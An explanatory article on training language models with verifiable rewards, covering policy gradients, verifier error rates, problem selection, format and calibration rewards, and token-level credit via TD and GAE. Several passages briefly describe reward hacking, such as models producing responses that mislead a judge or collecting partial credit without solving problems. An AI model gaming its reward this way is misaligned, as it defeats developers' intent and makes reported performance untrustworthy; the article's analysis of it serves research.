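# Training reasoning models with verifiable rewards: the training loop, the estimation of token-level credit, and the reliability of the reward

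## The training loop and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more probable. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming. They apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). RLVR is a large part of how developers build reasoning models, which are language models that write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

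Reinforcement learning is much older than language models. It covers any method by which a system uses a numerical reward to improve its choices without being shown the correct one. RLVR uses the same vocabulary and most of the same mathematics, and a single sum is enough to introduce both.

### One problem, four responses

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the problem: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The answer is 77. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw from those probabilities picks the next one, so the same question produces different responses on different tries. Suppose that four tries come out like this:

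| Working | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all eight primes and adds correctly | 77 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Starts correctly from 2, forgets 19 | 58 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Starts from 1, as if it were a prime | 78 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Starts from 3, forgets 2 | 75 | 0 | −0.25 |

A program of a few lines computes the values in the reward column. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, and the program extracts the contents of the box and compares them with 77. It does not check the working, so a response with two errors that cancelled out would also receive a reward of 1.

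The algorithm then turns rewards into credit by subtracting the average reward, 0.25, from each response's reward. The result is positive for the correct response and negative for the others. In the simplest scheme, every token in a response receives that response's result as its credit. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that each token of the correct response becomes slightly more probable at the point where it occurred, and each token of the wrong responses slightly less probable. It then samples new responses from the updated model.

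Real training runs use the same process at a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained for 10,400 steps, each on 32 questions with 16 responses per question. Lambert writes that RLVR can revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Such heavy repetition isn't required, since DeepSeek's run made only 1.6 passes over its questions.

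No one shows the model a correct solution. If all four responses had been wrong, every reward would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which fits Lambert's observation that this training seems to have become viable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards.

### Policy, prefix, value and advantage

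The *policy* is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over the next token. A *response*, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete sampled output, including both the working and the answer. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the tokens the model has written so far. In the terms of classical reinforcement learning, the prefix is the "state" and the next token is the "action". Text is simpler than most classical problems in that adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, whereas a robot that takes a step may slip, so the same action can lead to different states.

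The *verifier* is whatever assigns the reward. In the example it assigns an *outcome reward*, a single number given at the end of the response, with no reward before it. Classical methods often discount rewards that arrive later, but language-model training normally does not. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token in a response therefore has the same return, the final reward.

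The *value* of a prefix is the expected final reward when the policy continues from it. With a reward of 0 or 1, this is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer. Suppose that every response to the primes problem opens with the words "The prime numbers less than 20 are", and that the policy then writes 2 with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.2. Half of the responses that continue from 2 end correctly, and none of those that continue from 1 or 3 do. The value is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before the first number, 0.5 after the policy writes 2, and 0 after it writes 1 or 3.

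The *advantage* of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. For the 2 it is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, and for the 1 or the 3 it is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the prefix, $a_t$ for the token that follows it, $V$ for the value and $r$ for the final reward,

$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and at the last token $r$ takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$. This difference of successive values is the temporal-difference error, on which a whole family of classical methods rests. The identity needs the true value function, though, and in practice nobody has that. Researchers have only estimates of it, and much of the disagreement among RLVR methods is about how to make them.

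In the table, the response that ended in 58 began well, with a 2 whose advantage was +0.25. The mistake came at the end, where the 19 was missing, but the simple scheme gave every token in the response, including the 2, a credit of −0.25. In the response that ended in 77, the same 2 received +0.75. Half of all responses that begin with 2 succeed, so the average credit for that token is (0.75 − 0.25) / 2 = +0.25, exactly its advantage. The scheme's credit is correct on average, but its error in each single case adds noise to training.

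### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training aims to raise the expected reward. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, that quantity is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list, so the algorithm needs a form of the gradient that it can estimate from samples. Calculus supplies one. Since the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, one can write $\nabla \pi$ as $\pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the sum becomes an expectation again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

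$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make token $a_t$ more probable after prefix $s_t$, and the reward sets how far to move. The algorithm uses only the reward's value and never its derivative, so the reward can come from a regular expression, a compiler or a proof checker.

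With rewards of 0 and 1, this plain version reinforces correct responses and ignores wrong ones. Wang and colleagues show that, apart from a scaling by length, it is then equivalent to a simpler method that samples responses from the current model and trains it to imitate the correct ones. The gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. For example, if the policy already solves a problem every time, the true gradient is zero because there is nothing to gain, yet each sampled response has a reward of 1 and pushes the policy towards its own wording. These pushes cancel only over many samples.

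Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward removes much of this. In the extreme case a baseline of 1 removes all of it, since every response then has a credit of zero. What makes the subtraction legitimate is that it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that $b$ depends on the prefix alone and not on the token chosen there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big] = b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

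$$= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A poor baseline therefore still leaves the gradient estimate correct on average and only increases its variance. The value $V(s)$ is the natural choice of baseline, because the reward minus the value is a one-sample estimate of the advantage. Lambert traces the form of the estimator with a baseline to Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, and adds that noise is a particular problem where rewards are sparse, since each return is then either 0 or 1.

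The group average in the primes example breaks the condition slightly, because it includes each response's own reward. Leaving that reward out of the average satisfies the condition. The correct response then has a baseline of 0 and a credit of +1, and each wrong response has a baseline of 1/3 and a credit of −1/3. These credits are the earlier ones multiplied by 4/3, so for a group of fixed size, leaving the reward out changes only the length of the step.

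### Rewards from human preferences

RLVR's training setup comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. In RLHF, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They use policy gradient to train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

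Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept the objective of RLHF and replaced the reward model with a verification function. Their policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\,v(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $v$ is 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The second term, also a legacy of RLHF, penalizes the policy for drifting away from the model it started as; Lambert reports that many later reasoning runs have dropped it.

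Replacing a reward model with a verification function hardly changes the formula, but it changes which tasks can be used and how training can fail. A reward model can score responses that have no answer key, such as an explanation of opportunity cost. However, its score only predicts what people prefer, and a policy optimized against it for a long time can find text that scores well but that people would not prefer. A verification function checks the result directly and needs no preference data, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result and doesn't measure clarity or tone unless someone writes a rule for them.

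DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had seen such models lead to reward hacking (gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend) in large runs. For general requests, where it had no rule to apply, it used preference models, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, after finding that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The verifiable reward alone did better and gave less noisy results.

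A checking program is still not safe to optimize without limit. In the *Tülu 3* experiments, weakening the drift penalty during training on GSM8K generally lowered the model's average score over a broad set of tests. The checker had graded the answers accurately, but the model's other skills got worse. Lambert, who took part in those experiments, writes in his textbook that training on mathematics and code usually uses no reward model because models are robust to over-optimization there. That claim is too strong even for the *Tülu 3* results.

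Developers commonly use both kinds of reward on the same model. *Tülu 3* put RLVR after preference training, and DeepSeek-R1 combined the two in its last stage.

### Origins and public record

The parts of RLVR appeared separately. Training on checked answers has forerunners in 2022 and 2023, including the "self-taught reasoner" work, which used ground-truth answers to select a model's own reasoning for further training. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as its baseline, much as in the primes example, so it doesn't need a separate network to predict values. GRPO later became closely associated with RLVR, but its first runs were not strictly RLVR because a trained reward model scored the responses, although that model's training labels came from checking answers.

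OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributed the model's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, and reported that accuracy kept rising with more of that training and with more time spent on each answer.

The name came in November 2024 from *Tülu 3*, an open project of the Allen Institute for AI. According to Lambert, the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" covers more tasks, such as programming problems that have many correct solutions and no single reference answer, but whose solutions a test suite can check. The team trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does train a value network. The gains were modest.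 On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 and made the approach famous, chiefly because R1-Zero had started from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version on 17 September 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, told Science News that the company had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*). *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that other groups were by then trying to apply the methods beyond mathematics and code.

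By 2026 RLVR had become standard background in research. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on cheaper fine-tuning, defines it much as *Tülu 3* did. A programmatic verifier provides a reward, usually based on the final answer, and the policy is trained to maximize the expected reward. Most published evidence about large runs comes from developers who release their model weights. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models for 2025 alone, ten of which came with all or most of the training data, though a few describe models or datasets made without reinforcement learning.

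Lambert counts o1, a closed model, among the first successful deployments of RLVR, but OpenAI did not name the training reward or the algorithm in its announcement. The inference that o1 was trained this way is fair, because OpenAI emphasized its gains in competition mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, and DeepSeek later reached similar scores on a competition mathematics exam with a published recipe. It is still an inference, and the reward may not have been purely rule-based, since OpenAI mentions using a learned scoring function to choose among o1's finished answers in some tests. The same caution applies to any later model whose developer reports "reinforcement learning" without saying what was rewarded.

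## Choosing tasks and checking answers

RLVR can use only problems that a program can check, so choosing the tasks and choosing the verifier are largely one decision. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found errors in every type of verifier. Some were wrong answers accepted as correct, and others were correct answers rejected.

A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it rewards, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Many studies report precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from precision alone, because precision also depends on how often the model answers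 correctly.

### Matching a final answer

An answer checker first extracts the answer from the response, usually from a box or from the words after "The answer is". It then normalizes the text, for example by removing spaces and dollar signs. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer, which may mean an identical string, a number within some tolerance, or an expression that algebra software can reduce to the same form. As in the primes example, it does not check the working.

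*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three widely used checkers. The one in the training library verl mostly compares strings, while those from the Qwen team and Hugging Face also parse mathematical notation. On a strong model's responses to problems from four mathematics datasets, all three had a precision of at least 0.99. Recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 depending on the dataset, and averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93 for the three checkers. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. Wrongly rejected answers included 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for choosing 4 items from n. Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attributed to those models solving more of the problems with complicated answers.

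Checkers reject many correct answers for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and ran four checker configurations on the results. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For the default configuration of Hugging Face's checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

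Xin describes the inputs behind that range as identical, but scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the number of cases varied from 22,953 to 31,266. Also, 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range is 57.5% to 88.3%, and the checker that ranked first drops to second. Neither range gives the false-negative rates of a training run, because a model doesn't write every variant equally often. The audit is still good evidence that the same response can pass or fail depending on a setting that few papers report.

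Answer-checking rules can also accept wrong answers. One of the four configurations tries an exact match, then a numerical match within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, then a symbolic match. Xin tested it with answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, where an error of one is at most 0.01% of the reference and so falls within the tolerance.

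The most quoted figure on false negatives comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. Both models considered 38.5% of the responses correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses only. The paper's abstract wrongly describes it as a share of all model-generated responses, and Xin wrongly cites it as a false-negative rate, which would be a share of all correct responses. The study sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, roughly a million in all. If the checker accepted most of the remainder, the false-negative rate was around 10%, which agrees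 well with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured.

### Running the code

For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs the model's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. This shows only how the program behaves on those inputs. A program that fails only on empty lists will pass any suite that doesn't include one. The suite also doesn't measure speed, security or readability unless it includes tests for them.

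Test suites with too few tests accept wrong programs. *Is your code generated by ChatGPT really correct?* (2023) expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates then fell by up to 28.9%. They also report a 2026 study by Zhang of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong. The longer suite also contained errors, so counting every disagreement as a false positive overstates how often the shorter suite accepts wrong programs.

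Tests reject correct code when they demand something that the task description doesn't. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. According to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audited problems were not a random sample, and flawed tests are one reason why models often fail a problem. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

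When a model is asked to write better tests, the new tests can reject correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan (2026) in which 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote as repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Checking a proof

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. It is the strictest verifier in use, but it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, someone might mistranslate a problem into a claim about every natural number smaller than zero. Any such claim is true because no such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of it.

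Such faults are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five Lean benchmarks (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were empty in the way just described, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. The risk grows when a program translates into Lean. One pipeline that converts a model's answer into Lean before proving it reached a precision of 84.5%, well below that of ordinary answer matching on mathematics.

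### Comparing with a reference by model

A language model can also act as the verifier. The developer gives it the reference answer and the answer from the model being trained, often with the question, and asks whether the two answers agree. The verifier can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a rule for it. It still depends on the reference answer, and it normally checks only the final answer.

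If a question asks for a simplified expression, an unsimplified one is wrong even if it equals the reference, as *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. To apply that rule, a judge needs to see the question as well as the two answers. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for judges from more than 1.3 million responses. They removed the cases on which weaker models already agreed and sent the remaining disputes to human annotators. They also left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with unclear tolerances, so even this deliberately hard benchmark omits tasks for which developers most need a judge.

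Gupta and Joshi conclude that model judges lean towards accepting answers. Their clearest figures, which they credit to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), are for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On these problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

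In other measurements, judges leaned towards rejecting. Huang and colleagues gave six general-purpose models the responses that Hugging Face's checker had not accepted. Precision on the four datasets ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 and recall from 0.33 to 0.77. Precision was higher than recall in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, so in those cases the judges wrongly rejected more responses than they wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi themselves mention a reward model with a false-positive rate of 2.0% that rejected 39.2% of correct responses. It is fair to warn that an untested judge may lean towards accepting, but not all judges do.

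A common compromise is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected responses to a judge. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets for the checkers, Huang and colleagues found that adding a small judge this way raised recall from 0.877 to 0.903 and lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.954. All these figures come from fixed sets of responses. A model's responses change during training, and it may start producing ones that mislead the judge. A later section covers this problem.

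### When the reference is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, a verifier that compares answers perfectly still rejects every correct response to that problem and rewards the wrong answer in the key. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps of mathematical reasoning. They also describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang (2026) tried to build a training set with deliberately wrong labels, using a model's answers that had been marked wrong. Of these labels, 16.4% were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

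Some questions are ambiguous and have no single right answer, so Liu and colleagues added a third label, "invalid", to the usual "correct" and "incorrect". It covers faulty questions and answer keys, as well as responses that break off or repeat themselves. A reward of 0 or 1 cannot represent this label, so a developer has to find and remove such problems before training.

### From error rates to rewarded responses

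The effect of an error rate depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are really correct, $\rho^+$ the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate. The share of rewarded responses that are correct is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-\rho^-)}{p\,(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\,\rho^+}.$$

Take a verifier with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 responses:

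| True success rate | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Correct share of rewarded | Correct share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 3% |
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 99% | 49% |

In every row, the verifier rewards 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. Most rewards go to correct responses on problems that the model solves 20% of the time, but almost three in four go to wrong responses on problems that it solves 2% of the time. A correct response is still 18 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the reward provides some signal, but the signal is weakest on the hardest problems.

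The last row helps in interpreting the published figures. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in twenty will still reach a precision of 0.99 if the model is usually right, so a precision measured on a strong model's responses may not hold for a weak model or for hard problems. For the same reason, a false-negative rate of only 10% can mean that nearly half of the rejected responses are correct. The 38.5% in *TinyV* is the kind of result to expect when an ordinary checker grades a capable model.

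### Selecting and generating problems

A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts earn the same reward, so developers select problems by pass rate, the share of sampled responses that the verifier accepts. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems that one model solved at most 20% of the time and a stronger model solved once in four attempts.

A pass rate depends on the checker as well as the model. If a checker rejects most correct answers to a problem, the problem looks hard, so selecting hard problems tends to select checking failures too. Dropping every problem with a pass rate of zero removes many with a wrong reference answer, but it also removes sound problems whose answers are awkward to parse. Xu and colleagues note that developers often exclude such problems from both training and evaluation. The remaining set is cleaner, but it no longer represents the subject,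 and a good score on it is weak evidence of how the model would do on the problems left out.

More problems can be obtained by generating them along with their checkers. This works best where checking is much easier than solving, as with a Sudoku grid. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small Python programs. Each program has a generator that produces random instances at a chosen difficulty, a template that turns an instance into a question, and a checker. In one program, the instance is a grid of numbers, and the task is to find the lowest total along any path from corner to corner. Higher difficulty means a larger grid. The checker computes the lowest total itself and compares it with the model's answer.

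He and colleagues began with about 100 keywords and eight programs for each. A language model reviewed the code and the questions, and the team measured how often a model solved instances at five levels of difficulty. They discarded programs for which the model's success rate did not fall significantly as difficulty rose, which removed tasks that were trivial or impossible at every level. The remaining 418 programs supplied 16,000 training problems. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on these problems improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME gain is better evidence of transfer, because some of the keywords came from BIG-Bench Hard problems. One weakness is that the same language model wrote and reviewed the checkers, and a mistaken rule that survives review will apply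 to every instance the program generates.

### Format rewards and partial credit

An answer checker has to find the answer, so many developers also reward the format, for instance by requiring the final answer between two tags. He and colleagues multiply a format score of 0 or 1 by an answer score of 0 or 1. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward even if it is well formatted, and a correct answer in the wrong place also gets none, which is a deliberate false negative. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the scores instead, so a well-formatted response gets some reward even when its answer is wrong. This gives the model a signal early in training, before it can solve anything, but it also lets the total reward rise without any gain in correctness.

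Partial credit extends the idea to the content of a response. In Chen and colleagues' system, the model receives some facts and rules and decides whether a proposition is true, false or unknown. It writes one line of reasoning for each possibility and, for "true" and "false", a formal proof that Lean checks. The reward for the final answer applies to the whole response. Each line of reasoning also receives its own reward, which applies only to that part of the text, for reaching the right verdict, for a valid proof where one applies, and for consistency with the final answer. A correct guess with an invalid proof therefore receives less reward than a correct answer with a valid one. The line for "unknown" gets no reward from Lean, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Average scores on three models rose by 1.83% to 6.39% over the strongest baselines, but the system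 also repairs failed proofs at test time, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward design.

The more parts a reward has, the more ways a model can collect some of it without solving the problem. For example, a program that always returns zero may pass several tests in a suite. It receives some reward if each passed test earns a fraction of a point, but none if the program must pass every test.

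### Guessing and calibration

With a reward of 0 or 1, a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that has a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average by guessing, so training favours guessing over declining to answer. Training also doesn't reward the model for indicating that it guessed.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, describe a remedy that Damani and others had proposed in 2025. The model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

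$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability.

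Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct. Stating a confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while claiming certainty gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Because 0.09 is slightly more than the zero for admitting failure, this reward teaches the model to guess and state its confidence accurately rather than stay silent. A user can then decide whether 30% is good enough.

Puri and colleagues extend this to questions with several plausible answers, such as a diagnosis from incomplete symptoms. Their model lists a fixed number of different answers, each with a confidence. It earns a point for every correct answer, minus the average Brier score over the list. On a medical dataset, its lists scored 0.77 for correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for separate answers drawn from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. Single-answer accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. On short programming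 problems it rose from 0.27 to 0.48, so the drop on the medical dataset isn't due to the method alone.

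## From one final reward to credit for each token

A verifier returns one number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. Giving every token the same credit, as in the primes example, is right on average but noisy. Classical reinforcement learning assigns credit more finely by training a second network, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic predicts the final reward from each prefix, and a token's credit depends on how that prediction changes when the token is added.

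A small example illustrates all the variants. Suppose a response has four tokens and the verifier marks it wrong, so the final reward is 0. The critic's predicted probability of success is 0.5 before token 1, 0.7 after it, 0.2 after token 2 and 0.3 after token 3. Real responses are far longer, so it may help to picture each token as a whole step of reasoning.

### Learning from changes in prediction

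Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 compared its evaluations of two successive positions and adjusted the earlier one towards the later one. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal results on this kind of learning. Its example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and a 75% chance on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and compares each forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

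An identity connects the two methods. Write $P_1, \dots, P_m$ for the successive predictions of an outcome $z$, and let $P_{m+1} = z$. Then

$$z - P_t = \sum_{k=t}^{m} (P_{k+1} - P_k),$$

because every prediction between $P_t$ and $z$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The error of a prediction is thus the sum of all the changes that come after it. Reinforcement learning adds rewards along the way and a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. Each change then becomes the TD error

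$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ now stands for the critic's prediction and not for the true value. For text with an outcome reward, $\gamma$ is normally 1 and $r_t$ is 0 until the last token. The TD error of a token is then the change in predicted success, and for the last token it is the final reward minus the last prediction. In the example the four TD errors are +0.2, −0.5, +0.1 and −0.3. They add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the first prediction.

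Sutton's TD(λ) is a family of methods for training the predictor, in which λ controls how far back each error reaches. The latest prediction receives the full error, the one before it receives λ times the error, the one before that λ² times, and so on. With λ = 1, the adjustments over a whole sequence equal those of ordinary supervised training on the outcome. With λ = 0, each prediction moves only towards the next one, so a later prediction replaces the outcome as the target, which is called bootstrapping.

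Sutton claimed that TD methods need less memory and computation at any one time, because each adjustment uses only two successive predictions and a running sum, and that they learn more from the same data. Needing less memory hardly matters for language models, since the training program stores the whole response anyway. It is much less clear whether TD methods also learn more from the same data when applied to text.

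### Mixing short and long estimates

TD(λ) improves the predictions themselves, whereas a policy gradient needs advantages. The same TD errors supply those too. One can estimate a token's advantage by looking $n$ tokens ahead:

$$\hat A_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t).$$

This is the $n$-step estimate. In the example, it equals a later prediction minus the current one, or the final reward minus the current prediction once $n$ reaches the end of the response. For token 1, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 looking one token ahead, −0.3 looking two ahead, −0.2 looking three ahead, and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 looking four ahead. Estimates that look only a few tokens ahead depend heavily on the critic, while the longest depends on how this one response happened to continue.

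Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated robots, averages all these estimates instead of choosing one. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the version for a sequence that ends. With $D$ tokens left, counting the current one,

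$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{D-1} \lambda^{n-1} \hat A_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{D-1} \hat A_t^{(D)}.$$

The weights add up to 1. For token 1 with λ = 0.95, they are 0.050, 0.048, 0.045 and 0.857, so the weighted average of +0.2, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.5 is −0.44.

GAE also has a simpler form. An $n$-step estimate is itself a discounted sum of $n$ TD errors, again because the predictions in between cancel. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ therefore appears in every estimate that looks at least $l+1$ tokens ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. Collecting the terms gives

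$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

For token 1 this is 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.9025 × 0.1 − 0.857 × 0.3, which is −0.44 again.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Prediction after it, or final reward | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 (the TD error) | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
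| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | −0.44 | −0.68 | −0.19 | −0.30 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

With λ = 0, only tokens 2 and 4 receive negative credit, so tokens 1 and 3 become more probable even though the response failed. With λ = 1, all four tokens become less probable. Token 2 still has the largest negative credit, followed by token 1, even though token 1 raised the predicted chance of success. The results for λ = 0.95 are close to those for λ = 1 only because the response is so short.

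At λ = 1, the critic's predictions still affect the credit of individual tokens. Token 1's credit of −0.5 is its own TD error of +0.2 plus token 2's credit of −0.7. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the credits of two neighbouring tokens always differ by the change in prediction between them. The critic's predictions therefore determine which of the two gets more credit, and the final reward raises or lowers both together.

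### Eligibility traces and the backward pass

Early implementations of TD(λ) worked forwards in time and kept a number called an *eligibility trace* for each state. The trace rises by 1 when the system visits the state and is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. Whenever a TD error occurs, each state receives that error multiplied by its current trace. In the four-token example with λ = 0.95, the traces of the four prefixes are 0.857, 0.9025, 0.95 and 1 when the last error of −0.3 occurs. The first prefix therefore receives −0.257, and adding its shares of the three earlier errors gives −0.44, the same total as before.

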